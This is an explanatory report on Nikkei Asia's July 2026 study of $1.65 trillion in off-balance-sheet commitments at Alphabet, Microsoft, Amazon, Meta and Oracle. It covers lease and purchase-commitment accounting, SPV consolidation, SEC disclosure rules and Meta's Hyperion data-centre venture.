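# Off-balance-sheet AI commitments at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle: Nikkei Asia's July 2026 study

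## Why signed obligations can stay off a balance sheet

On 21 July 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that "hidden debt" at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had grown eightfold in four years to an estimated $1.65 trillion. In *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn on opaque AI funding*, Yamada (2026) compared that sum with roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' balance sheets and wrote that the growth in hidden debt made risk harder for investors to assess.

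The companies have promised much of this money to landlords and suppliers for artificial intelligence (AI) data centres and processors. Fortune (2026) pointed out that such contracts are legitimate under accounting rules and that companies often disclose them in the notes to their quarterly statements, so "hidden" is too strong. "Debt" may also be too strong, depending on when a signed promise to pay becomes a liability. Under US rules, that differs for a lease, a purchase order and a building that someone else has borrowed money to construct.

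### Borrowings, liabilities and commitments

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a single day. Borrowings are money the company has already received and must repay, usually with interest. They include bonds, notes, bank loans and commercial paper (short-term notes sold to investors). Total liabilities are borrowings plus everything else the company owes on that day, such as suppliers' bills, accrued wages, taxes, leases that have begun, and deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they haven't yet received.

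Off-balance-sheet commitments are contracts that bind a company to pay in future for something the other side has not yet handed over. A spending plan, such as a chief executive's announced hope of investing another $100 billion, is not a commitment until the company signs a contract.

In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, a fact check for the financial-data service Finterm, Leung (2026) found from the five companies' filings that they had $430 billion of borrowings within total liabilities of $1.35 trillion. Nikkei's comparison figure was therefore the companies' total liabilities, less than a third of which is debt in the ordinary sense. The $1.65 trillion consisted of leases that had not yet commenced and purchase commitments, in nearly equal parts. It was also an undiscounted sum of payments due over many years, whereas a balance sheet discounts long-dated items such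 as leases.

### From signature to handover: the lease rule

US companies account for leases under ASC 842, a standard issued in 2016 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules. Tenants must record nearly every lease longer than a year on their balance sheets, but only once the lease starts. For a data centre still under construction, that can be years after the parties sign.

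Signing the contract creates enforceable rights and obligations, but the tenant records no asset or liability at that point. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, part of the accounting firm's guide to the standard, explains that the tenant must disclose information in its notes about leases that have not commenced but "create significant rights and obligations". Analysts take the figures for uncommenced leases from this footnote.

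A lease commences when the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. For a data centre, that means handover. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer on the investment site Second Order, describes handover as the day when the building is finished, the cooling works and the power is on. A lease signed in 2026 on a hall that opens in 2029 would stay in the footnotes for three years. But commencement can come earlier than this description suggests. In an example from Deloitte, a retailer's contract names 30 June as the start date, but the retailer gets access on 1 March to fit out the shop. For accounting purposes, the lease commences on 1 March, whatever the contract says about rent. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that takes control of a bare hall to install its own equipment would have to record the lease before it had paid anything.

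When a lease commences, the tenant records a lease liability, equal to the present value of the remaining payments, and a right-of-use asset, which represents the right to occupy the building over the term. The asset equals the liability plus any rent paid in advance and the direct costs of arranging the lease, minus incentives received from the landlord. In one of Deloitte's examples, a machinery lease with a liability of $65,328, direct costs of $750 and incentives of $2,500 produces an asset of $63,578. Because the two entries are nearly equal, commencement increases both the company's assets and its liabilities but leaves its net worth about the same.

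Some rent is never included in the lease liability. Deloitte describes a tenant that pays 2% of its gross sales and no fixed rent, and so records no lease liability even after moving in. A lease can also become unprofitable for the tenant before the building is finished and handed over, perhaps because demand for computing has dropped. FASB wrote that the tenant should then apply the general rules on contingent losses, but it did not specify when those rules would require a liability. Deloitte tells companies in that position to consult their accounting advisers.

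### What discounting does to a $15 billion lease

Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a data centre at $1 billion a year, with rent due at the end of each year. Until handover the footnote shows the plain total, $15 billion. At handover the company discounts each payment for the time it must wait. With a discount rate of 6%, the first payment is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $943 million, and the last is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.06¹⁵, or about $417 million. Adding up all fifteen gives

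present value = $1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $9.7 billion.

So a $15 billion commitment becomes a liability of $9.7 billion, with a right-of-use asset of about the same size. The result is sensitive to the rate:

| Discount rate | Liability at commencement | Share of the $15 billion in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $11.1 billion | 74% |
| 5% | $10.4 billion | 69% |
| 6% | $9.7 billion | 65% |
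| 7% | $9.1 billion | 61% |
| 8% | $8.6 billion | 57% |

The tenant must discount its rent at the rate implicit in the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise at its incremental borrowing rate, which is roughly what it would pay to borrow a similar sum against collateral over a similar term. Either way it uses information available at commencement, so nobody can convert today's footnotes into future liabilities exactly. The rule also means that a company whose borrowing costs have gone up will record a smaller liability for the same rent.

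Discounting reduces the recorded amount by a larger share when the lease is longer. Leung found terms of up to 30 years in the five companies' disclosures, and at 6% a 30-year lease at $1 billion a year would go from $30 billion in the footnote to $13.8 billion on the balance sheet. Discounting does not change what the tenant pays, which in the 15-year case is still $15 billion over the whole term. In the first year of that lease, interest adds about $580 million to the liability and the rent payment takes off $1 billion, leaving $9.3 billion at the end of the year.

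### Purchase contracts and take-or-pay

An order for chips has no commencement date of this kind. Accountants class it as an executory contract. Deloitte's *2.2 Scope*, citing a FASB task force, defines this as a contract under which "there remains something to be done by either or both parties". Until the supplier delivers or the buyer pays, the buyer records neither the chips nor the obligation to pay for them. When the chips arrive, the buyer records them as equipment and their price as a payable until it pays.

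Once the supplier has delivered, the buyer must record the full amount it owes under the contract, even if it expects the supplier to settle for less. Deloitte gives the example of a manufacturer that owes patent holders a royalty on each machine it sells. The manufacturer records the royalty for every machine it has sold, including those the patent holders are unlikely ever to check. It records nothing for machines it has not yet sold, although the same contract covers them.

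Take-or-pay contracts fit this reasoning somewhat less well, because they are economically close to debt. A buyer may be able to cancel or reduce an ordinary order for future supply, but under take-or-pay it owes a minimum payment for each period whether or not it takes delivery. A cloud company that has reserved electricity or computing capacity therefore pays for it even if it goes unused. The accounting is nearly the same as for an ordinary order, because the supplier must still make the power or capacity available in each future period. The buyer records each minimum payment when its period arrives and discloses the payments for the remaining years in the notes.

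The same holds even when the contract has become a bad bargain. If a company agrees to buy computing capacity for five years and the market price then halves, it is committed to paying more than the capacity is worth. Under specific rules, companies must recognise losses on some firm commitments, such as orders for inventory. For contracts outside those rules, Deloitte reports that accruing the loss is generally inappropriate, based on comments by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. FASB's task force discussed the problem, could not agree, and recommended that FASB itself take it up. An overpriced supply contract may therefore not show on the balance sheet until the payments start to pass through the accounts.

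Disclosure rules are looser for these commitments than for leases. Companies must report significant commitments in their notes, including commitments to buy or build new facilities, according to O'Reilly's *ASC 440 Commitments*, a summary of the relevant standard. The standard has detailed requirements only for certain "unconditional purchase obligations", the class that includes take-or-pay contracts. According to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), these requirements apply only when three conditions are all met: the buyer can cancel only in limited circumstances, more than a year remains on the contract, and the parties negotiated it as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will supply the goods or services. A multibillion-dollar chip order unrelated to financing the chipmaker's factory would fall outside the detailed rules, however firm the order was.

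Fortune said that much of the hidden debt will become official at some point. That is true of leases with fixed rents, which go on the balance sheet at their discounted value, but less true of purchase commitments. As Leung observes, those may become equipment, inventory or an operating expense, and the resulting payable may last only until the buyer pays the invoice. They add to borrowings only if the company borrows to pay.

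### Data centres that borrow in their own name

A technology company can also obtain a data centre by having a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) borrow the money. SPVs supplement ordinary bonds, which *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, describes as the big technology companies' primary source of financing. Typically, the technology company and an investment firm set up the SPV as a separate legal entity and each put in some equity. The SPV sells bonds or takes out loans, pays the builders and owns the finished building. The technology company leases the building, and its rent covers the interest and principal. Lenders rely on the tenant's credit although the tenant is not the borrower. *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (Ni, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Nikkei article, reports that Meta uses this arrangement for its data centre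 in Louisiana, which it leases from a $27 billion venture in which it holds 20%.

The US consolidation standard, ASC 810, determines whose balance sheet carries the bonds. Ordinarily a company consolidates an entity, adding all its assets and debts to its own, when it holds a majority of the votes. But many SPVs have too little equity to support themselves, and a company must consolidate one of these "variable interest entities", regardless of its share of the votes, if it has both control and exposure. Control means the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance. Exposure means an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive gains, that could be significant to the entity.

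An SPV might raise $8 billion from bonds and $2 billion from equity, with the technology company providing a fifth of the equity. If the technology company does not have to consolidate the SPV, it reports a $400 million investment and none of the bonds. Under the lease rules, it discloses the lease in the footnotes until handover, then records it on the balance sheet. If it does have to consolidate the SPV, it reports a $10 billion data centre and $8 billion of borrowings. The lease is then removed from the accounts because a company cannot owe rent to itself.

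A tenant that would lose heavily if the building fell in value can still leave the bonds off its balance sheet if another party makes the decisions that matter most, such as those about construction or about selling or reletting the building. Identifying those decisions takes judgement, and a small change in the contract can alter the conclusion. According to KPMG's handbook, however, a company that guarantees someone else's debt must generally record a liability for the guarantee, though this can be much smaller than the debt itself. Anyone adding up these obligations also has to avoid double counting, because the SPV's bonds and the tenant's future rent are largely the same money.

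### Where the figures appear

US-listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q. They disclose commitments in the notes to the financial statements, usually under "leases" or "commitments and contingencies". They also disclose them in the part of management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) on liquidity, the company's ability to meet its cash needs.

Companies were easier to compare when the SEC required all but smaller companies to put their contractual obligations in one table in the annual report, sorted into five types, including purchase obligations. FindLaw's *MD&A Disclosure on Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements and Aggregate Contractual Obligations* shows that the table also had four columns for when payments fell due, with the dividing lines at one, three and five years. The table had no materiality threshold, so a company had to include every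 contract in the five categories.

In November 2020 the SEC voted to abolish the contractual obligations table. It reasoned in *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) that the financial statements already contained much of the same information, often in machine-readable form, and that compiling the table was a burden; one multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries had complained of the time it took. Opponents replied that investors most need to see all the cash commitments in one place during a crisis, and cited the Covid-19 pandemic then under way. Two SEC commissioners, Allison Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, also objected, saying that the table gave investors "critical insight into supply chain and risk management" (quoted in Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, 2020).

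The SEC conceded that some information might be lost, but argued that accounting standards already required companies to assess the categories in the table, except for "certain purchase obligations". Purchase commitments now make up about half of the July total, so that exception matters more than it may have seemed to in 2020.

In place of the table, companies must now discuss their material cash requirements from known contractual and other obligations, over the next 12 months and beyond, and state the type of obligation and the period. They choose the categories and the layout. In the same release, the SEC removed the separate MD&A section on off-balance-sheet arrangements, which it had adopted in 2003 to implement part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies are instead instructed to cover these arrangements in the general discussion. They must still discuss material obligations that arise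 from dealings with unconsolidated entities, including SPVs, even when nothing appears on the balance sheet. One commenter had warned that the change would let managers hide these arrangements. The SEC answered that the new instruction, together with accounting standards, would lead to enough disclosure.

The five companies use this freedom differently. According to Sean, Microsoft reports its uncommenced leases directly beneath the table of payments due on existing leases, and Alphabet does much the same. Meta includes them with its other contracts in its commitments note. Amazon lists them on a line of a commitments table, split by year, and Oracle describes them in text as "additional lease commitments".

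Quarterly reports also create a timing problem. Deloitte's *15.5 Annual and Interim Disclosures* explains that the interim reporting standard's only explicit lease requirement applies to landlords, while tenants have a general duty to report significant changes. A company may therefore update its lease figures every quarter but its purchase commitments only once a year. In Leung's reconstruction, Microsoft's share of the July total combined a lease figure from March 2026 with a purchase figure from June 2025.

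## What the Nikkei study counted and how the total divides

### What Nikkei published

On the study's method, Yamada writes only that Nikkei examined recent financial statements "and other materials" from the five companies, and that the data "includes some estimates". Leung read the whole article and still had to infer from the companies' filings how Nikkei had arrived at its total.

The article's text gives amounts for only two companies. Meta had about $420 billion in off-balance-sheet commitments, which Yamada calls nearly triple its recorded debt. Oracle had $273.3 billion at the end of May 2026, more than 30 times as much as four years earlier. Together they make up 42% of the July total, which leaves about $957 billion for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

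Ted's *Exposé Reveals Big Tech is Hiding From Investors the True Amount* (2026), on the trade site Strata-gee, reprints a Nikkei chart with a caption about rising hidden debt but takes no further company amounts from it. Two other long accounts of the article, bangkokbiznews' *เจาะลึก ‘หนี้แฝง’ 5 บิ๊กเทคเดิมพัน AI* (2026) from Thailand and 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026) from China, also give amounts only for Meta and Oracle. The amounts for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon therefore have to come from their filings.

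Much of the rest of the article covers how the companies pay for their data centres. According to 金融界's summary, their investment has outgrown their profits, so they are raising money from bonds and new shares. Nikkei also warned that some of the demand for AI is circular, because Nvidia and the large technology companies invest in data-centre operators and AI firms, which return the money by buying chips and cloud services. All five companies declined to comment on their hidden debt, according to bangkokbiznews. The industry generally answers that future revenue will cover the commitments.

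### Rebuilding the total from filings

Leung added $821.4 billion of uncommenced leases to $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments and got $1,650.7 billion, after rounding. The total for the same two categories had grown 8.0 times since fiscal 2022, as Nikkei reported. The wrong categories might have matched Nikkei's total by luck, but probably not its growth rate as well, so Leung very likely found the method that Nikkei used.

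Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager at the investment firm RIA Advisors, divided the total by company in Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026). For three of the companies he shows the parts:

- Alphabet had $75.6 billion of uncommenced leases and $332.4 billion of purchase and other contractual commitments, or $408 billion.
- Microsoft had $196.6 billion of uncommenced leases, about $32 billion of construction commitments and about $110 billion of purchase commitments, or $338.7 billion.
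- Amazon had $106.35 billion of uncommenced leases and $103.77 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, or $210.1 billion.

With Meta at $420 billion and Oracle at $273.3 billion, his figures add up to $1,650.1 billion, less than $1 billion from Leung's total.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lebowitz may have copied Nikkei's amounts for Meta and Oracle. He says he took his data from the companies' filings, but his amounts for these two are the same as Nikkei's, he does not break them down, and he describes one as "estimated" and the other as "reported". If he did copy them, his independent check covers only Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. His figures for those three add up to $956.8 billion, compared with the $957 billion that remains in Nikkei's total after subtracting Meta and Oracle.

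Leung's totals allow a combined check of Nikkei's figures for Meta and Oracle. Subtracting Lebowitz's leases for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon from Leung's $821.4 billion lease total leaves about $443 billion for the other two companies. The same subtraction for purchase commitments leaves about $251 billion. The sum is $694 billion, compared with $693 billion when Nikkei's published amounts for the two companies are added. The five-way division therefore holds to within a few billion dollars, about as precisely as Nikkei's rounding allows.

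| Company | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Share of total | Date of the figures | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $420 billion | 25% | March 2026 | Nikkei's, in Yamada |
| Alphabet | $408 billion | 25% | March 2026 | Reconstructed by Lebowitz |
| Microsoft | $339 billion | 21% | Leases March 2026, purchases June 2025 | Reconstructed by Lebowitz, dates from Leung |
| Oracle | $273 billion | 17% | May 2026 | Nikkei's, in Yamada |
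| Amazon | $210 billion | 13% | March 2026 | Reconstructed by Lebowitz |
| Total | about $1,650 billion | | | |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. When the study came out, the latest quarter reported by Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon had ended in March 2026. The figure for Microsoft's purchase commitments, $142.1 billion of its total, was already more than a year old. Yamada does not say which of Nikkei's figures are estimates, but the two reconstructions make large estimates unlikely.

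Yamada warned that the figures might rise, because every company except Oracle was due to start reporting new results the next day. By 23 July, Leung had found that Alphabet's next filing alone raised the five-company total to $2.14 trillion. The table shows how the study's original total divides, but Alphabet has since moved far ahead of Meta.

### The $1.35 trillion comparison

Nikkei compared the July total with "roughly $1.35 trillion in debt". As Leung showed, that figure is the companies' total liabilities, of which only $430 billion is borrowings. A reader of Nikkei's article would therefore think the companies owed lenders more than three times what they do. The commitments are 1.2 times total liabilities and 3.8 times borrowings, so correcting the label does not make them look any smaller.

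The same confusion seems to affect the claim that Meta's hidden debt is nearly triple its recorded debt. Lebowitz repeats the claim and puts the recorded debt at about $140 billion. But he also calculates that Meta's ratio of debt to equity (the owners' stake in the company) is 0.36, or 2.08 with the $420 billion in commitments included. Those ratios imply equity of about $244 billion and debt of only about $88 billion. The $140 billion is probably Meta's total liabilities, in which case its commitments are closer to five times its debt.

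Other outlets compounded the error by adding the two totals. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) credited Nikkei with an estimate of roughly $3 trillion in "total debt", less than half of it on balance sheets. About a seventh of that $3 trillion is borrowings, and the rest is other liabilities and payments for goods and buildings that the companies have not yet received.

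Some of the July total resembles debt, as Leung accepts while rejecting the word for the whole. The leases are closer to debt than the $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. If all $821.4 billion of leases were on the terms of the 15-year lease worked out earlier, with a 6% discount rate, the companies would eventually record about $530 billion of lease liabilities, more than all their present borrowings. This is only an illustration, because actual terms and rates will differ.

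Nikkei has also published a different $1.35 trillion figure that does measure debt. According to the technology news site Notebookcheck, a Nikkei Asia article based on QUICK FactSet data reported that about 1,300 large technology companies worldwide had roughly $1.35 trillion in interest-bearing debt, about four times as much as ten years earlier. The two totals match by coincidence, and the debt figure covers loans, bonds and similar borrowings at many more companies, so it does not support calling the five companies' total liabilities "debt".

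### Disclosed in the notes

Leung and Lebowitz could rebuild the total because the companies had disclosed the commitments in public filings. Nikkei did not accuse the companies of concealment. Yamada calls the practice legitimate and says only that it may make risks hard for retail investors to recognise.

Some of the coverage left out this distinction. Ted wrote of "questionable practices" meant to conceal debt from investors. TechSpot called the sum "technically disclosed" in a subheading and "undisclosed" in the text below it. The Wire, an Indian news site, more accurately reported that the companies disclose the obligations, but not where most investors look.

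To repeat Leung's calculation, an investor has to gather the amounts from the notes in five companies' filings. Professional investors can be expected to do this. Lebowitz argues that bond buyers look for anything that might affect a borrower's credit, including off-balance-sheet commitments. Morgan Stanley had already analysed the matter for its clients, and the rating agency Moody's had drawn attention in February to leases that had not yet started. But private shareholders who look only at the balance sheet would see none of the $1.65 trillion.

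Citing the *Financial Times*, Ni reports a separate and more serious complaint from Moody's. The agency found "limitations" in US accounting rules that let large technology companies hide tens of billions of dollars of potential liabilities during the data-centre boom. It may be fair to call these amounts hidden, but they are a small fraction of the July total, which the companies had disclosed.

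### Not all of it is for AI

The total includes more than AI investment, although Yamada attributes the growth in hidden debt to it and several headlines shortened this to "AI debt". The purchase commitments that Leung counted cover energy, inventory, content and other goods and services, as well as equipment, computing capacity and construction. Lebowitz describes Microsoft's uncommenced leases as "primarily" for data centres. He also says that Alphabet's $408 billion includes roughly $30 billion in equity-derivative structures, which are contracts tied to share prices and don't themselves provide computing capacity.

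Neither of them separates AI from everything else, which would be hard to do because the same data centre, running on the same electricity contract, can train an AI model and store a customer's payroll records. The 2022 baseline gives a very rough idea of the proportions. That year, before most of the AI build-out, the five companies had about $206 billion of commitments in the same categories. If their non-AI businesses still needed that much, those businesses would account for an eighth of the July total. They have probably grown since 2022, but AI could still explain most of the increase.

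### The Enron comparison

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in a network of special-purpose vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* says that Nikkei's article mentioned the case, and a Russian summary, ServerNews' *Американские ИИ-гиганты задолжали гораздо больше, чем отражено в их отчётности* (2026), ends with it. Ni calls Enron a warning for markets but says that it was fundamentally different from the technology companies. Udinmwen (2026) made the comparison in the headline of an article for the technology site TechRadar, *The next Enron?*, and The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* said that the companies were using "the trick that toppled Enron".

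The argument for the comparison is that technology companies also use SPVs to keep debt off their balance sheets. The Next Web gives the example of Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana data centre, for which an SPV that Meta set up with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital borrowed $27 billion. Meta is the only tenant, but it argues that it need not record the debt because someone else would have to find a replacement tenant. This argument concerns control, one of the two conditions for consolidating an SPV. Meta clearly has some exposure to losses, the other condition. Ted reports that Meta has guaranteed to cover investors' losses if it no longer needs the data centre and ends the lease.

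Gil Luria, an analyst whom The Next Web quotes from Bloomberg Law, rejects the comparison with Enron. "Enron's crime wasn't having special purpose vehicles," he said, but "hiding them". Investors know that Hyperion's vehicle exists, roughly how much it owes and who the tenant is. Tom's Hardware points to two further differences. Enron used its vehicles to hide troubled assets and reported unrealised gains on trading contracts as current income. The site does not accuse the technology companies of hiding failing assets or of fraud, but it finds the way they report their commitments concerning.

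SPVs also account for much less of the July total than the comparison implies. The whole $1.65 trillion consists of purchase commitments and uncommenced leases, which stay off a balance sheet whether or not an SPV is involved, although The Next Web describes the sum as "tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles". Lebowitz lists SPV financing as a third source of the total, but neither his company figures nor Leung's two categories contain a line for SPV debt. That debt affects the total only through the rent that a technology company has agreed to pay the SPV.

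The accounting consultant Tom Selling, also quoted by The Next Web, asked, "What if one of these companies was a house of cards" and this accounting treatment was propping it up? Luria's point about disclosure does not fully answer him, because investors can know what a company has promised to pay and still overestimate its ability to pay. That ability depends on the company's future income. Enron's investors, by contrast, lacked basic facts about what it already owed, and nothing in Nikkei's study suggests that the five companies have withheld such facts.

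### Binding contracts, not spending plans

These objections do not overturn Nikkei's central finding that the five companies had signed contracts to pay about $1.65 trillion in the future. The total consists of uncommenced leases, purchase commitments that the companies described as non-cancellable or unconditional, take-or-pay contracts, construction commitments, minimum cancellation fees and other contractual obligations. Leung found no voluntary spending plans in it. A company generally needs a right to cancel or the other side's consent to get out of one of these contracts.

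The contracts are not all equally firm, however. Leung notes that some disclosures include open purchase orders and that some contracts set only a minimum quantity. Others let the buyer cancel for a fee, or require payment only when the supplier delivers or a project reaches a milestone. If a developer never finishes a data centre, for example, the technology company may never owe the rent. The companies could probably avoid paying part of the $1.65 trillion if they stopped expanding now, though neither Leung nor Lebowitz estimates how much.

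The payment schedules and lease terms that Leung found run from one to 30 years, and some of the later payments have no stated final year. A purchase commitment due within a year can put more immediate pressure on a company's cash than a much larger lease whose rent runs into the 2040s. But such a long lease also exposes the company to more risk that demand will change.

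## Meta and Oracle: what their filings show

Nikkei gave totals for Meta and Oracle but did not divide them into leases and purchases. The companies' filings show that leases made up 43% of Meta's commitments, and contracts for cloud capacity, equipment and construction made up the other 57%. About 95% of Oracle's commitments were leases, nearly all for data centres.

### Meta's $420 billion in March 2026

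Meta disclosed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of "non-cancelable contractual commitments" in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 31 March. The total of $420.55 billion confirms Nikkei's figure. Nikkei evidently treated Meta's total liabilities of $151.6 billion as its debt. The commitments were 2.8 times that amount, but 7.2 times the $58.7 billion Meta owed on bonds.

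The leases cover data centres, network infrastructure and colocations, which are spaces in shared data centres. They start between 2026 and 2036, and the longest runs for 30 years.

Most of the other $237.67 billion is for cloud capacity from other companies, servers and network equipment, data centres, and consumer devices for Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. Meta does not publish an amount for each, although they will affect its accounts differently. Servers and buildings become assets, and Meta spreads their cost over the years it uses them. Under a cloud contract, another company usually owns the chips and the building, and Meta records the fee as an expense as it uses the capacity. The provider includes the same contract in its backlog of expected revenue.

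At least one supplier has asked Meta for security. Under a multi-year purchase agreement, Meta set aside $5 billion of money market funds for escrow and cannot spend the money on anything else until it has met its purchase obligations. The $5 billion is an asset on Meta's balance sheet, while the purchases it secures appear only in the notes.

Of the $237.67 billion, $42.25 billion was due in the rest of 2026, $47.65 billion in 2027, and about $148 billion in later years. According to the same note, Meta signed infrastructure contracts in April that added about $24 billion. Nikkei's figure leaves these out, so it was already too low when the study appeared in July.

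Only a partial figure is available for 2022. The data site opencapital.sh, in *Other Contractual Commitments*, has a series for Meta labeled "thereafter", which suggests that it covers only payments due after the years Meta listed separately. It was $22.35 billion in September 2022 and $17.48 billion in March 2023. The series leaves out leases and nearer payments, so it can't show by what multiple Meta's commitments have grown, but it helps date the increase. The amount stayed between $15 billion and $33 billion until June 2025, then nearly tripled in one quarter to $81.19 billion.

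### Nearly double in six months

Meta's commitments grew faster after March than Nikkei's readers could have known.

| Date | Uncommenced leases | Purchase and other commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion | $628.3 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.3 billion |

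The June lease figure comes from BTW Media. The June purchase figure comes from *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, which quotes Meta's filing. Sean (2026) gives both September figures in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, found the same $454.52 billion of purchase commitments in Meta's report for that quarter.

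Meta's commitments now equal almost half the July total for all five companies. Between March and September, its lease commitments grew by 95% and its purchase commitments by 91%.

Meta's near-term bills have grown even faster than its total commitments. In March it had committed to pay $47.65 billion during 2027. By June the figure was $81.65 billion, and by September it was $121.41 billion, two and a half times the March amount. Another $45.85 billion was due in the last three months of 2026, more than Meta had expected in March to owe for the remaining nine months of the year. Still, $287 billion of its purchase commitments, or 63%, falls due after 2027, and payments on leases that run for up to 30 years are spread even further out. MBI Deep Dives argues that investors need not worry about such totals because most of the money falls due years from now, but the newsletter concedes that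 it may have to reconsider if the obligations keep growing.

The buildings Meta has agreed to rent may also be late or unsuitable. BTW Media warns that grid connections, turbines and permits can all be delayed, and that Meta does not disclose in aggregate what protection its contracts provide against such delays. A late handover would postpone the rent, but also the computing capacity Meta had planned to use. A building finished on time could still be wrong for Meta's equipment, because Meta is choosing sites years before it knows how much power and cooling its future servers will need.

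### What Meta's totals leave out

Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of further cloud capacity over five years. It reports this amount separately because the obligation is contingent. The cloud provider can sell the capacity to other customers, and whatever it sells reduces what Meta must buy. In effect, Meta is insuring the provider against a fall in demand for computing, when the provider would have most trouble finding other customers and Meta would be least likely to want more capacity.

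As Sean notes, Meta counts only the minimum when a contract's price or quantity can vary. It also leaves out clean and renewable energy contracts that have no fixed or minimum volume. As of September, these ran for nine to 25 years. Meta will probably spend a good deal under them. The amount will depend on how much energy it buys, and Meta does not estimate it.

Legal penalties are also separate from the commitments. According to Rijo, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle cases brought by 52 attorneys general, and a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion civil penalty on the company in October. A company records a liability for such losses once they are probable and it can estimate them. Meta has set aside an undisclosed amount for the New Mexico penalty and intends to appeal.

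### Hyperion, from the venture to the guarantee

Only a small part of what Meta has promised for Hyperion, its Louisiana data-centre campus, is in the July total.

Meta set up the venture with Blue Owl in October 2025. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%, as Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reported. Each side agreed to pay its share of the development costs, which total about $27 billion, for the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property.

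Blue Owl raised part of its money through debt, which Meta said was sold to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. The venture's debt and its development budget are separate figures, though both are about $27 billion. Bloomberg put the total financing, debt and equity, at $30 billion. The amount above the budget may cover interest and other costs during construction.

Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases begin in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in all. Rent for the first four years is about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion. The footnote includes only the first four years because, under the lease rules, a tenant counts an optional renewal only if it is reasonably certain to use it.

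A four-year lease would be poor security for lenders who had paid for a campus designed for one tenant. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation and starts at about $28 billion, then declines. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions apply, it must pay any shortfall between the campus's market value and the guaranteed value at that date. For example, if the guaranteed value had fallen to $24 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

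Even with the guarantee, the debt, rated A+, carried an interest rate about 2.25 percentage points above that on US Treasury bonds, according to news reports reposted by invest24. On $27 billion, that is roughly $600 million a year more than the US government would pay. The extra cost compared with Meta's own bonds is smaller, because Meta also pays more than the government. Still, the venture has to recover its interest from the rent, so Meta is paying for flexibility and for keeping the bonds off its balance sheet.

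Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at $45.99 billion, well above what the campus will cost to build. The figure is the sum of four years of rent, the full guarantee, Meta's investment so far and the money it has yet to contribute. Subtracting the first three from the total leaves about $3.3 billion still to be contributed.

| Part of the arrangement | Amount | In the July total? |
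|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | Yes, as an uncommenced lease |
| Rent under renewal options | Depends on renewals | No |
| The venture's debt | About $27 billion | No |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to about $28 billion | No |
| Meta's investment by March 2026 | $2.37 billion | No, it is an asset on the balance sheet |
| Meta's remaining contributions | About $3.3 billion | Unclear |

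Hyperion's rent is therefore about 3% of Meta's $420 billion. If Nikkei had counted the guarantee at its full value, Meta's figure would have been about $448 billion. That would have overstated the likely cost, since Meta would owe the full amount only if it left while the guarantee was at its highest and the campus was worthless.

### The argument over consolidation

Meta justifies not consolidating the venture by saying it does not control the reletting or sale of the properties. It handles construction and day-to-day management but considers these less important to the venture's finances.

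Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged this judgement in its audit of the 2025 accounts, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). US auditors must identify "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult or subjective judgement. Flagging one does not mean the auditor disagrees with the company, so the headline is too strong in calling this a warning.

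The judgement is hard because it depends on how likely Meta is to leave. If Meta stays for 20 years, the power to choose a new tenant may never be used. That power matters more if Meta is likely to leave, but Meta is then also more likely to have to pay under the guarantee. Meta counts only four years of rent, records nothing for the guarantee because it does not consider payment probable, and treats reletting as the decision that matters most.

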